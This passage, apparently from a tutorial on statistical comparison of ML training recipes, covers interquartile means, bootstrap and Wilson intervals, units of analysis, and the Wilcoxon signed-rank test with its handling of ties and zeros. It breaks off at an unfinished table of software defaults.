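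The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise between the mean and the median. It pools all runs on all games, drops the bottom and top quarters and averages the rest. Extreme scores can't dominate it, and it uses far more of the data than the median, so it needs fewer runs to detect a given improvement. Many researchers now use it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) uses the IQM because a few runs with unusually high scores can inflate a mean. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) gives the same reason and names *Breakout*, *Boxing* and *Krull* as games easy enough to produce very high scores.

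### How much of this applies to accuracies

The objection to the mean is weaker for accuracies, because they can't exceed 100%. One task out of twelve can move the mean by at most 8.3 points, so no task can distort it as much as *James Bond* did. But gaps between variants are often small too, so one task can still account for most of the gap. In Example 1, Task 7 contributes 4.3 points of the 5.5-point gap in means.

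The IQM doesn't solve that problem, because it removes extreme scores, and task 7 has an extreme difference between two ordinary scores. The baseline's 10% and variant B's 62% are both in the middle half of their lists, so the IQM keeps them. It also averages over fewer tasks than the mean does, so task 7 accounts for 8.7 points of the 10.3-point IQM gap.

The objection to the median applies fully to accuracies. But the IQM shares part of the weakness, since it can also discard zeros that make up as much as a quarter of all the scores. In Example 1, it drops three of the baseline's four zeros and all three of variant B's.

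Suppose that there are many runs, and that failed runs score 0% and successful runs score 95%. The successes fill the top of the sorted list, so if their share p is between 25% and 75%, they make up (p − 0.25)/0.5 of the middle half, and the IQM is 95% times that fraction. If p is below 25%, the IQM is 0%, and if p is above 75%, it is 95%.

| Share of runs that succeed | Mean | Interquartile mean | Median |
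|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 38 | 28.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 57 | 66.5 | 95 |
| 80% | 76 | 95 | 95 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 95 |

When the success rate rises from 40% to 60%, the mean rises by 19 points, the IQM by 38 and the median by 95. That is why the IQM gap in Example 2 is about twice the gap in means. When the success rate rises from 80% to 100%, only the mean changes, so a researcher who fixes a recipe that used to fail one time in five will see no improvement in the IQM or the median.

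Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. They found rare catastrophic failures of DQN, a standard algorithm, in nearly every environment they tried. In a simulated moon landing, some copies flew off into space, and in a simulated walk along a cliff, a few learned to jump over the edge every time. Dropping those runs hides a fault of the algorithm. They think the IQM is most useful for a collection of tasks, some trivial and some close to impossible, and report that its proponents intended this use. Example 1 fits that description better than Example 2.

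In *SUN* (2026), which trains simulated agents to explore, one version of the method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median. It collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes, and the IQM trimmed those seeds. The median still reflected them because a collapsed seed lowers the average for its maze. *SUN* presents this as an argument for the IQM, which describes typical performance. But the collapses are probably the most important result in the table for someone who can train only once.

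When Sahu and Pandey trained their website agent ten times on the filter task, about 40% of the runs clustered near a 9% click rate and 60% near 80%. They correctly concluded that a mean with a standard deviation was the wrong summary, and reported an interquartile mean of 56% instead, with an interval from 19% to 81%. But 56%, like the mean, lies between the clusters. They also gave the share and position of each cluster, which are more informative.

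### Putting an interval around the number

Any summary of a few runs would come out differently with other seeds, so it needs an interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook formula for a mean assumes roughly normal data or a large sample. The bootstrap avoids that assumption by using the observed runs as a stand-in for all the runs that might have happened. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified version for a table with several tasks and several runs per task:

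1. For each task separately, draw as many runs as the task has, at random and with replacement. Some runs will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the summary, such as the mean or the success rate, from this new table.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times and keep every result.
4. Sort the results. The value with 2.5% of them below it is the lower end of the interval, and the value with 2.5% above it is the upper end.

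Ma and colleagues, for example, had three seeds on each of 56 games, so each of their 50,000 resampled tables had 168 scores, three per game. "Stratified" means that the program draws scores separately for each game. If it drew from all 168 scores together, some tables would have six runs of an easy game and none of a hard one, and the interval would mix differences between games with differences between seeds.

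Example 2 has only one task, so the procedure is simply to redraw ten runs per variant. The intervals come out as follows.

| Summary of Example 2 | Baseline | New variant |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% to 70% | 30% to 90% |
| Mean | 11 to 68 | 30 to 87 |
| Median | 1 to 96 | 2 to 97 |

The medians are 3 and 94, but their intervals cover almost the whole scale. A comparison needs an interval for the gap itself, computed by resampling both variants each time and subtracting, because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, two overlapping intervals don't settle whether the variants differ. For Example 2, the interval runs from −20 to +60 percentage points for the gap in success rates and from about −20 to +57 for the gap in means, so ten seeds per variant are not enough to tell which recipe is better.

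The bootstrap can only reuse the runs it has, so it does badly with very few. Agarwal and colleagues found that their intervals were too narrow with three runs per game and good with about ten or more. This is partly because, with n runs, the bootstrap understates the standard error of a task's mean by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.82 for three runs and 0.95 for ten.

Small samples can miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues describe an environment in which about 5% of DQN runs do very badly. A sample of ten runs will include none of these failures about 60% of the time, and the bootstrap then gives a narrow interval around a value that is too high. They found that about 20 runs were enough for an accurate interval in this case, and 30 for an accurate average.

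The extreme case is a set of identical results. Ma and colleagues tested their method in a football simulation, and one of the rival methods never won in the corner-kick scenario with any of 20 seeds. Its win rate appears in their table as 0.0, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. However often a program redraws from 20 zeros, it will get zeros. But a recipe that works one time in ten would still fail on all 20 seeds 12% of the time. For a success rate, the Wilson interval avoids this trap. With k successes in n runs, p = k/n and z = 1.96, it is

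(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 0 successes in 20 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is 0% to 16%. In Example 2, the interval is 17% to 69% for the baseline and 31% to 83% for the new variant.

A stratified bootstrap can't give a useful interval for Example 1. With one run per task, every resampled table is identical to the original. A program would report an interval of zero width, which doesn't measure how much another seed would change the result. Resampling the twelve tasks instead gives an interval of about −0.5 to +15 points for the gap in means. This interval measures how much the gap depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. It is so lopsided because task 7 is missing from about a third of the resampled tables and appears two or more times in about a quarter.

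### Which number to report

If the plot shows two clusters of runs on one task, the researcher should report the success rate, the mean accuracy of the successful runs and the number of runs, as Zhao and colleagues did for their counting task.

The threshold must be above the accuracy of random guessing and fixed before the final runs, ideally in a range where no pilot scores fall. In Example 2 the choice hardly matters, since any threshold from 4% to 92% gives four successes against six. In Example 1 it matters a lot, because Variant B leads by six tasks to five at 50% but the two are level at 70%. A researcher who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could choose one that favors a particular variant.

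Comparing success rates takes many seeds, because each run contributes only a yes or a no. *Memory or a Clock* (2026), a study of memory in agents that act in small grid worlds, calculated that it would take 93 seeds to detect a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that learn the task. A 5-point difference would take 369, roughly four times as many. The number also depends on the rates, because success counts vary most when the rate is near one half. With true rates of 0.4 and 0.6, a researcher would need nearly 100 seeds per variant to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If only five runs per variant are possible, the paper can still list all five scores, but its claim should be correspondingly modest.

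The mean is the right summary of expected accuracy, even when the accuracies form two clusters. A model trained with the new recipe in Example 2 has an expected accuracy of 58.5%, although no single model will score near that. The mean also works for tasks of uneven difficulty because accuracies are bounded, but one task can still dominate the gap. Recomputing the gap without the task that has the largest difference checks for this. The IQM is a reasonable addition when there are many tasks and some are trivial or impossible for every variant. It should not replace the mean when the paper is partly about failures.

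The median should be reported with the full distribution, either as a list of scores or as a plot. A performance profile is a compact plot that shows, for every threshold from 0 to 100, the share of runs that score above it. It is the dip test's staircase plot turned upside down, and a long flat stretch marks the gap between two clusters. The height of the curve at a threshold is the success rate, the area under the curve is the mean, and the curve crosses one half at the median. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) argues that model rankings become unstable when scores are widely spread or skewed, and that people who repeat an experiment should try to reproduce the distribution of results instead of a single figure.

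Many papers report only the median of three or five seeds. When runs either succeed or fail, that median mainly shows which outcome was more common, so readers should look for the individual runs in the appendix before believing a gap of 90 points.

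## Deciding what counts as one observation, and what to pair

A p-value depends on the number of independent observations, which is often far smaller than the number of scores in the table. The unit of analysis is what counts as one independent observation, and it depends on which of the three questions the researcher is asking.

| Question | One observation | Natural pair |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two trained models is better on this task? | An item | Both models' marks on the same item |
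| Which recipe is better on this task? | A training run | Usually none |
| Which recipe is better across tasks? | A task | Both recipes' accuracies on the same task |

Measuring the same unit repeatedly makes its score more precise but doesn't add an observation. If two models answer each of 1,000 questions five times, the comparison has 1,000 observations, because the five answers to a question share its difficulty. Likewise, a training run tested on 10,000 items instead of 100 still counts as one run.

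The claim also determines what has to vary between runs. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that a comparison of two families of models should vary every training setting, such as the learning rate, as well as the seed, because runs that differ only in their seeds cover a small and biased part of each family. Of the 85 language-processing papers in Bethard's survey, 24 compared models by varying only the seed. This objection applies to claims like "this architecture is better than that one", but varying only the seed is enough when the claim is about two recipes with all their settings fixed.

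### What pairing removes

Pairing removes whatever raises or lowers both scores together. In Example 1, where that is mostly the difficulty of the task, the correlation between the variants' accuracies is 0.94. For two sets of scores with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation ρ, the variance of the paired difference is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The accuracies have a standard deviation of about 43 points for each variant, but their differences have a standard deviation of only 15, so the standard error of the mean gain is 4.4 points with pairing and 17.6 without it. An unpaired comparison would need about 16 times as many tasks to be as precise.

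A pair is legitimate if the two scores share something that affects both, such as the same task, item or test set. Sharing a seed number usually isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues note that the starting weights a seed produces in a small model have no meaningful relation to those it produces in a larger one. Two variants of the same size can start from identical weights if they share a seed, but they still may not succeed or fail on the same seeds. A researcher can check by computing the correlation between the variants' scores across seeds.

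If the correlation is near zero, pairing by seed number is harmless but useless, provided the researcher fixed the pairs in advance. But the result depends on the pairing, so anyone who changes the pairs afterwards can change the p-value. The lists in Example 2 are sorted, so their ten rows look like pairs. The new variant is ahead in nine of them and level in the other, and the signed-rank test gives p = 0.004. If one list is reversed, the same twenty scores give a p-value above 0.5. Sorting the columns of a spreadsheet separately is enough to create false pairs like these.

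Sometimes a seed does define a real pair. Schroeder (2026), in *Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts*, compared two programs that judge whether requirements from two cybersecurity standards match. Each of ten seeds determined a split of the same 396 labelled examples into training and test sets. Both programs used that split, so an easy test set would help both. The program with extra features describing the argument behind each requirement did better, with p = 0.0049 on the main score.

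The seeds are not fully independent, although Schroeder calls the seed "the unit of independent replication". Each training set has 333 of the 396 examples, so any two of them share at least 270. If those 396 examples happen to suit the extra features, the extra features will do better in most of the ten divisions. The p-value is evidence that the advantage doesn't depend on one lucky division of the data, but it is much weaker evidence about requirements outside the dataset.

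### Counting repeats as new evidence

Suppose a researcher repeats Example 1 with ten seeds per variant, and every seed gives exactly the scores in the table. Pairing by task and seed produces 120 pairs instead of 12, and the p-value from the signed-rank test, explained in the next section, falls from 0.20 to about 0.00003. With only three such seeds, it would be 0.02.

The ten seeds show that training is stable, so the +52 on task 7 was not one lucky run. But variant B is still better on seven tasks and worse on two, and the researcher knows no more than before about how it would do on a thirteenth task.

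Real seeds never agree perfectly, so the damage depends on how much the gain varies from task to task. Let σ_task be the standard deviation of the true gain across tasks, and σ_seed the standard deviation of the noise in the difference measured with one seed. With T tasks and S seeds per task, the standard error of the mean gain is

√(σ_task²/T + σ_seed²/(T × S)).

More seeds shrink only the second term. A researcher who treats all the differences as independent in effect uses √((σ_task² + σ_seed²)/(T × S)), which shrinks toward zero as seeds are added. With 12 tasks, ten seeds and both standard deviations at 10 points, the correct standard error is 3.0 points and the pooled one is 1.3. A test at the 5% level using the pooled figure would give a significant result about 40% of the time even if the recipes were equally good on average.

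### Three recent analyses

SMOTE creates artificial examples of a rare class in the training data. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested whether it makes a model's predicted probabilities less trustworthy, as measured by calibration error. A model is well calibrated if, say, events that it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The experiment had five datasets, two types of model and ten seeds, and the signed-rank test used the 100 combinations as matched pairs. Calibration error rose from 0.052 to 0.061 with SMOTE (p < 0.001).

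The error rose on all five datasets. But if each dataset counts as one observation, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, because five fair coins all land the same way with that probability. The much smaller p-value comes from repeating the measurement on the same data with two types of model and ten seeds. It is good evidence that the error would rise again on these five datasets, but little evidence that it would rise on a sixth.

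The same pooling makes tiny differences significant. The average AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, was 0.850 for models trained on the original data and 0.848 for models trained with SMOTE whose probabilities were then corrected. That drop also has p < 0.001, but Liu calls it negligible and attributes the p-value to the sensitivity of a paired test on 50 matched results.

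Pooling can also move a result across the 5% line. In *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) changed how a language model chooses which of its sub-networks to use for each piece of text. They trained the standard design and their own at three sizes and tested every model on nine benchmarks. One-sided paired t-tests of whether the mean gain was above zero gave p = 0.089, 0.233 and 0.135 for the three sizes. Pooling the 27 benchmark-and-size pairs gave p = 0.037, and they concluded that the improvement was reliable.

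Most of the gain came from one benchmark, SST-2, in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The new design gained 4.5, 8.0 and 4.6 points on SST-2 at the three sizes, about 82% of the total gain over all 27 pairs. The other 24 pairs gained 0.16 points on average. The standard design scored about 49% on SST-2 at every size, no better than guessing. Pooling all 27 pairs counts SST-2 three times. Averaging each benchmark over the three sizes first leaves nine pairs, and the figures in the paper then imply a one-sided p-value of at least 0.12. The better evidence for the new design is that it predicted held-out text more accurately at all three sizes.

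Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn about the problem in their own analysis in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*. They compared methods of choosing small sets of programming tasks to predict a coding agent's score on a full benchmark. To do this, they drew 1,000 artificial benchmarks of 250 tasks each from a pool of 500 and ran signed-rank tests on the 1,000 paired errors. Two such benchmarks share about 125 tasks on average, so the p-values are too small. When the researchers searched for benchmarks with little overlap, they could keep only three of the 1,000.

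They therefore relied mainly on effect sizes and repeated the main comparison with only nine units, each a group of about 111 artificial benchmarks of similar difficulty. One of their methods beat the strongest simple alternative in all nine groups (p = 0.004 on a sign test, which counts only wins and losses). Another won in all nine groups when choosing 5% of the tasks, but in eight (p = 0.039) when choosing 10%.

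A sample size of nine groups is far more defensible than one of 1,000, though the nine groups aren't independent either. The agent run that defined the difficulty levels failed 235 of the 500 tasks. A benchmark at the hardest level contains 225 of those, and one at the next level contains 200, so the two share at least 190 tasks. Because of this overlap, even the p-values for nine groups are probably somewhat too small.

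### Three ways to handle repeated runs

The simplest remedy is to take the mean score over seeds within each task before testing. A median over seeds would hide how often training fails. In Example 1 with ten identical seeds, averaging brings the 120 pairs back to 12, and the p-value returns to 0.20. This method is transparent and works with any paired test, but with few tasks the test has little power to detect a real difference. With only five tasks, a two-sided signed-rank test can't reach p < 0.05 whatever the scores are.

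Clustered resampling is a bootstrap that redraws whole tasks and keeps all the seeds of each chosen task together. For the ten identical seeds, it gives the same 95% interval as for one seed, about −0.5 to +15 points. Redrawing the 120 differences separately would give about +3 to +8, which wrongly excludes zero. When seeds within a task vary, the bootstrap can also redraw seeds, but it should still redraw tasks first. With five or six tasks, the interval is too narrow, for the same reason as in a bootstrap with five or six runs.

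A hierarchical model estimates the variation between tasks and the variation between seeds separately. In its simplest form, the difference measured on task t with seed s is

d = μ + a_t + e_ts,

where μ is the average gain across tasks, a_t is the extra gain or loss on that task, and e_ts is noise from the seed. The model has two advantages over plain averaging. It can handle tasks with different numbers of seeds, and it estimates whether more seeds or more tasks would do more to reduce the uncertainty. The usual version assumes that a_t and e_ts follow normal curves, which is a poor description of runs that either succeed or collapse. A version that models the chance of success on each task suits those runs better. With very few tasks, the estimate of the variation between them is unreliable in either version.

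A researcher who cares only about the tasks in the table can treat them as fixed and compare the methods across seeds on each task separately. With five datasets, this gives five separate comparisons, each with its own sample of runs. This design is reasonable, but it can't support a claim that a method is better in general.

### Tests for unpaired runs

Example 2 has ten unpaired runs per variant. Four tests are common for data of this form.

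| Test | What it compares | p for Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-sum test | The ranks of the runs, with both variants sorted into one list | 0.40 |
| Welch's t-test | Mean accuracy | 0.39 |
| Permutation test | Mean accuracy | 0.40 |
| Fisher's exact test | Number of successful runs | 0.66 |

Welch's t-test divides the difference between the means by its standard error, √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B), where s is each variant's standard deviation and n its number of runs. Here that is 19.1 / 21.9 = 0.87, below the value of about 2.1 needed for significance with ten runs per variant. Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's test does not assume the two variants have equal spreads.

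The permutation test shuffles the labels "baseline" and "new variant" among the twenty scores many times. Its p-value is the share of shuffles where the gap between the means is at least as large as the observed gap.

Fisher's exact test uses only the success counts, four out of ten against six out of ten. If the variant labels made no difference, the ten successful runs would be divided between the variants at random. They would split five and five 34% of the time, and every other split is at least as uneven as four and six, so p = 0.66. The permutation test gives a smaller p-value because it also uses differences of a point or two within the clusters. It therefore counts only about half of the four-six splits as at least as extreme as the observed result, while Fisher's test counts them all. For a claim about how often training works, Fisher's test is more sensible.

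Fisher's test never exceeds its stated Type I error rate, but it has little power with ten runs per variant. If the baseline succeeds in four runs and the new variant in nine, p = 0.057, so only ten out of ten would be significant at the 0.05 level. The test also ignores how accurate the successful runs are, so it can't distinguish a variant whose successful runs reach 90% from one that succeeds equally often but reaches 97%.

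With five seeds per variant, it is easy to find a convincing difference that isn't real. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two algorithms for teaching a simulated robot to run, with five seeds each. Welch's t-test gave p = 0.031 and a bootstrap interval for the gap excluded zero, even though the algorithms' true performance was the same.

A year later, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how often such tests wrongly report a difference between distributions with the same centre. For every test and sample size, they repeated the same procedure 1,000 times, drawing a pair of samples and running the test at the 5% level. One of their distributions was bimodal, an even mixture of two normal curves.

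When both samples came from the same bimodal distribution, the bootstrap test reported far too many differences unless there were more than 40 runs per variant. When one bimodal distribution was twice as spread out as the other, the rank-sum test's Type I error rate stayed above 10% at every sample size. Welch's t-test performed best, although its Type I error rate was slightly too high with fewer than ten runs.

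More runs don't fix the rank-sum test because its formula can underestimate how much the result varies by chance. Suppose that one variant always scores about 48% and the other scores 0% or 95% with equal probability. Their expected accuracies are almost the same, and each is equally likely to beat the other. The result depends entirely on how many of the second variant's runs land in the upper cluster. For large samples, its variance is 1.5 times what the test assumes when it treats all the runs as coming from one distribution, so the test reports a difference about 11% of the time at the 5% significance level. This problem doesn't arise if the two variants have their clusters in the same places and succeed equally often. The rank-sum test is therefore safest as a test of whether two distributions differ at all, and riskier as a test of medians or means.

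Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test with a stricter cutoff, such as 0.01, and advise against the permutation test below 10 runs and the bootstrap test below 50. Their advice about the permutation test probably reflects how their own program calculated p-values. In their simulations with two bimodal samples of two runs each and a small true gap, the program reported a difference in about 29% of experiments. But two runs per variant allow only six ways of assigning the labels, and at least two of them give a gap as large as the observed one, so a correctly counted p-value can't fall below 0.33. Three seeds per variant are also too few for either the rank-sum or the permutation test, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.1.

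### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread between runs. For a test of means at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap, a common approximation for the number of runs per variant is

n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true gap. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. The simulations in Colas and colleagues broadly agree. About 20 runs were enough when the gap equalled one standard deviation, and 5 to 10 when it was twice that. They also trained two real algorithms 192 times each on the robot task. The gap between the means was 0.93 standard deviations, and detecting it took 10 to 15 runs per algorithm.

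Coding agents vary much less from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They used three language models, two programs that give the models tools, and two settings for how randomly a model picks its words, and ran each of the twelve combinations on the whole benchmark ten times. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores varied even at the setting meant to remove randomness. An improvement of two or three points between single runs may therefore be noise.

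The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at this level, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Detecting a one-point improvement would take 8 runs at the lowest standard deviation they observed, 0.7 points, and 51 at the highest, 1.8 points. They assumed that the scores of repeated runs are normally distributed, which is plausible for a total over 500 tasks, and eleven of their twelve sets of scores passed a normality test.

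These numbers apply to rerunning models that are already trained. They measure how much an agent's score varies when the model stays the same, so they help determine which of two agents is better on these 500 problems. Nine runs of one trained model don't show how another training run would have turned out. For that question, σ is the spread between training runs, which can be more than thirty times larger. In Example 2, that spread is about 49 points and the gap is 19, so the formula gives roughly 100 training runs per variant, about as many as comparing the success rates requires.

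## Running the Wilcoxon signed-rank test step by step

The signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, is the usual choice for the paired scores of Example 1. It ranks the differences by absolute size, then uses only their ranks and signs. Its null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, so a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of that size.

### From differences to a p-value

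1. On every task, subtract the baseline's accuracy from the new variant's.
2. Set aside the differences that are exactly zero.
3. Rank the remaining n differences by absolute value, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest. Differences of the same size share the average of the ranks they would occupy.
4. Add up the ranks of the gains, and separately the ranks of the losses.
5. Of all 2ⁿ ways to put a plus or a minus sign on the n ranks, count those whose smaller side has a sum no larger than the observed one. The p-value is this count divided by 2ⁿ.

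In Example 1, three differences are zero and nine are not.

| Task | Difference | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | 1 |
| 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 9 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 | +4 | 4 |
| 11 | +5 | 5 |
| 6 | +6 | 6 |
| 10 | +7 | 7 |
| 12 | −8 | 8 |
| 7 | +52 | 9 |

The two losses have ranks 3 and 8, which sum to 11. All nine ranks sum to 45, so the gains' ranks sum to 34. The gain of 52 points on task 7 gets rank 9, and it would still get rank 9 if it were only 9 points.

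If the null hypothesis is true, each rank is independently a gain or a loss with probability 1/2, so all 512 sign patterns are equally likely. One pattern has no losses, so its loss sum is 0. One has a loss sum of 1, one has 2, and two have 3 (rank 3 alone, or ranks 1 and 2 together). The counts for loss sums from 0 to 11 are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, which add up to 52. By symmetry, another 52 patterns have a gain sum of 11 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 104/512, or 0.20. A one-sided test for gains would give 0.10, but it is legitimate only if the researcher chose it before seeing the scores.

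Nobody has to list the patterns. If u(n, s) is the number of patterns of n ranks with loss sum s, then

u(n, s) = u(n − 1, s) + u(n − 1, s − n),

because the largest rank, n, is either a gain or a loss. With 50 pairs there are about 10¹⁵ patterns, but a program needs only some 64,000 additions to count them this way.

### The smallest possible p-value

The two-sided p-value is smallest, at 2/2ⁿ, when every task shows a gain or every task shows a loss. For results that are mostly gains, the table also gives the largest loss sum that is still significant at the 5% level.

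| Non-zero pairs | Smallest two-sided p | Largest loss sum with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 13 |

Six tasks can give a significant result only if the new variant wins on all six. In Example 1, a loss sum of 5 would have been significant, but the loss on task 12 alone contributes 8. The test uses only non-zero differences, and there can be far fewer of these than tasks. If both variants score zero on 15 of 20 tasks, the test has at most five pairs left, too few for a significant result.

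Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Long Live Fine-Tuning*. They compared language models that sort Reddit comments about false claims into those that spread the claim, correct it or do neither. They divided 900 comments into five groups, called folds, and computed each model's score on each fold. In nine of 17 comparisons, one model was ahead on all five folds, and the p-value was 0.063, the smallest possible with five folds. RoBERTa, a small model trained for the task, led the commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the p-value was still 0.063. Lee and colleagues point out that no comparison could have reached 0.05, however large the difference.

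They therefore relied mainly on a paired permutation test on the 900 individual comments, in which each shuffle swaps the two models' answers on a random half of the comments. Seven of the 17 comparisons were significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is clearly the better design for the models that had no training on the task, because their answers don't depend on the folds and grouping 900 comments into five averages only discards information. The test on RoBERTa, which they trained afresh for each fold, gives evidence about those particular trained copies.

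The limit also makes some published p-values easy to check. With five non-zero differences, the exact two-sided p-value can only be 0.0625, 0.125, 0.1875 or one of a few larger values. A reported p = 0.031 for five pairs comes from a one-sided test, and p = 0.043 comes from the normal approximation.

### The normal approximation

With many pairs, the loss sum follows a bell curve closely if the null hypothesis is true. Each rank i adds either i or 0 to the loss sum with equal probability, so it contributes i/2 to the mean and i²/4 to the variance. Adding these up over the ranks from 1 to n gives

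mean = n(n + 1)/4,

variance = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24.

For nine pairs, the mean is 22.5 and the variance is 71.25, so the standard deviation is 8.44. The observed loss sum of 11 is 1.36 standard deviations below the mean, which gives p = 0.17. Because rank sums are whole numbers and the normal curve is continuous, some programs apply a continuity correction, which moves the observed sum 0.5 towards the mean. This gives p = 0.19, closer to the exact 0.20.

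Each group of t differences of the same size reduces the variance by (t³ − t)/48. Suppose the loss on task 9 had been 4 points instead of 3, the same size as the gain on task 4. Both would get rank 3.5, the loss sum would be 11.5, and the variance would fall only from 71.25 to 71.125. If all nine differences had the same size, every rank would be 5 and the variance would be 56.25. The test would then depend only on the number of gains and losses, as in a sign test.

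The exact count is better whenever it is feasible, and for the numbers of tasks in most papers it takes a computer no noticeable time. The approximation can give a p-value that is too low or too high. For five gains out of five, it gives 0.043 instead of 0.0625, which is on the wrong side of the usual cutoff. For twenty gains out of twenty, it gives about 0.00009 instead of 0.000002. According to a message to the developers of the statistics language R, titled *Errors in wilcox family functions*, R's approximate p-values were badly distorted in this way, especially when they were very small. Small errors in such p-values matter little for one comparison, but they can matter when a paper makes many comparisons and uses a much stricter cutoff.

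### When both variants score the same

Zero differences are common when many accuracies are zero, because any task that both variants fail completely produces one. Wilcoxon's method drops all zero differences before ranking. In 1959 John Pratt proposed ranking all the differences, including the zeros, and then dropping the zeros' ranks.

In Example 1, the three zeros would take ranks 1 to 3 under Pratt's rule, and every other rank would rise by three. The losses on tasks 9 and 12 would have ranks 6 and 11, which sum to 17, and the ranks of the gains would sum to 55. The zeros have no sign, so there are still 512 sign patterns. Of these, 38 have a loss sum of 17 or less, so p = 76/512, or 0.15, compared with 0.20 under Wilcoxon's rule.

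Pratt argued that dropping zeros can make a variant's improvement look more significant when the variant does worse. His example has thirteen differences: 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. Without the zero, the two-sided p-value is 0.034. Lowering every difference by half a point shrinks the gains, increases the loss and turns the zero into a small loss, so the evidence for an improvement should weaken. But under Wilcoxon's rule the p-value falls to 0.027, because the test now has thirteen pairs instead of twelve. Under Pratt's rule it rises from 0.024 to 0.027.

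Pratt's rule doesn't always give the smaller p-value. *The three routines in R that calculate the wilcoxon signed-rank test give different p-values*, a post on an R mailing list, discusses another of Pratt's datasets, with differences of 0, 0, −2, −3, −5, 6, 9, 11, 12, 15 and 16. Wilcoxon's rule gives p = 0.055 and Pratt's gives 0.090. All three losses are smaller than any of the gains, so Wilcoxon's rule gives them ranks 1, 2 and 3, which make up 13% of the rank total. Pratt's rule gives them ranks 3, 4 and 5, which make up 19%. In Example 1 the losses are relatively large, so adding the same amount to every rank reduces their share.

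Wilcoxon's rule ignores the tasks that both variants fail, even when these are most of the tasks. If Example 1 had 100 tasks at zero instead of three, the p-value would still be 0.20. Pratt's rule would give 0.13, because adding 100 to every rank makes the ranks nearly equal, so the result depends mainly on how many gains and losses there are. Neither rule treats the 100 ties as evidence that the variants are about equally good, though a researcher might reasonably expect a test to do so. Both test only whether gains outweigh losses on the tasks where the variants differ.

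When many of the differences on a benchmark are zero, the p-value should therefore be reported with the number of zeros. "Better on seven tasks, worse on two and equal on 100" is a very different result from "better on seven, worse on two and equal on three". It also helps to say where the ties occurred, because two scores of 0% on a task usually mean that it was too hard to separate the variants, while two scores of 60% are some evidence that the variants perform similarly.

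Neither rule is always better at detecting differences. The statistician W. J. Conover found cases that favor each. With many zeros, Pratt's rule seems the safer default because it avoids the paradox, but the researcher should choose the rule before looking at the results. If the two rules give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05, the paper should report both.

### Differences that should be equal but aren't

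Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so differences that should be tied can come out unequal. In *Inconsistencies in wilcox.test*, a reply on the R developers' mailing list, Bolker (2019) showed that R computes 0.4 − 0.3, 0.3 − 0.2 and 0.2 − 0.1 as three slightly different numbers. The signed-rank test then gives them different ranks, although all three should equal 0.1.

The manual for SciPy, a scientific library for Python, has an example with four pairs whose correct differences are −0.025, 0.05, 0.05 and −0.05. The last three are tied in absolute value and should share rank 3, which gives a gain sum of 6 and a one-sided p-value of 0.5. When SciPy does the subtraction itself, rounding errors break the tie, so the gain sum becomes 5 and the p-value becomes 0.5625.

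The same errors can turn a zero difference into a tiny gain or loss. Suppose two variants each have three seeds on a task, with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for one and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the other. Adding them in those orders, a typical program gets a slightly larger sum for the first variant. The averages then differ slightly, so the test counts the difference as real and gives it the lowest rank.

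The fix is to compute the differences first, round them to about six decimal places and pass the rounded values to the test. Much coarser rounding creates false ties. For example, if the differences on seven tasks are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 2, 3 and −4 points, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.30. If a paper prints rounded accuracies whose differences are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and −4, recomputing the test gives 0.22. A small mismatch between a published p-value and one recomputed from a rounded table is therefore not a sign of an error.

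### What SciPy and R do by default

A paper that reports only "Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p = 0.17" leaves out which rule for zeros the software used and whether the p-value was exact. The defaults differ between programs and have changed over time. Example 1 gives four different p-values depending on these choices.

| Software | Zeros | Calculation | p for Example 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
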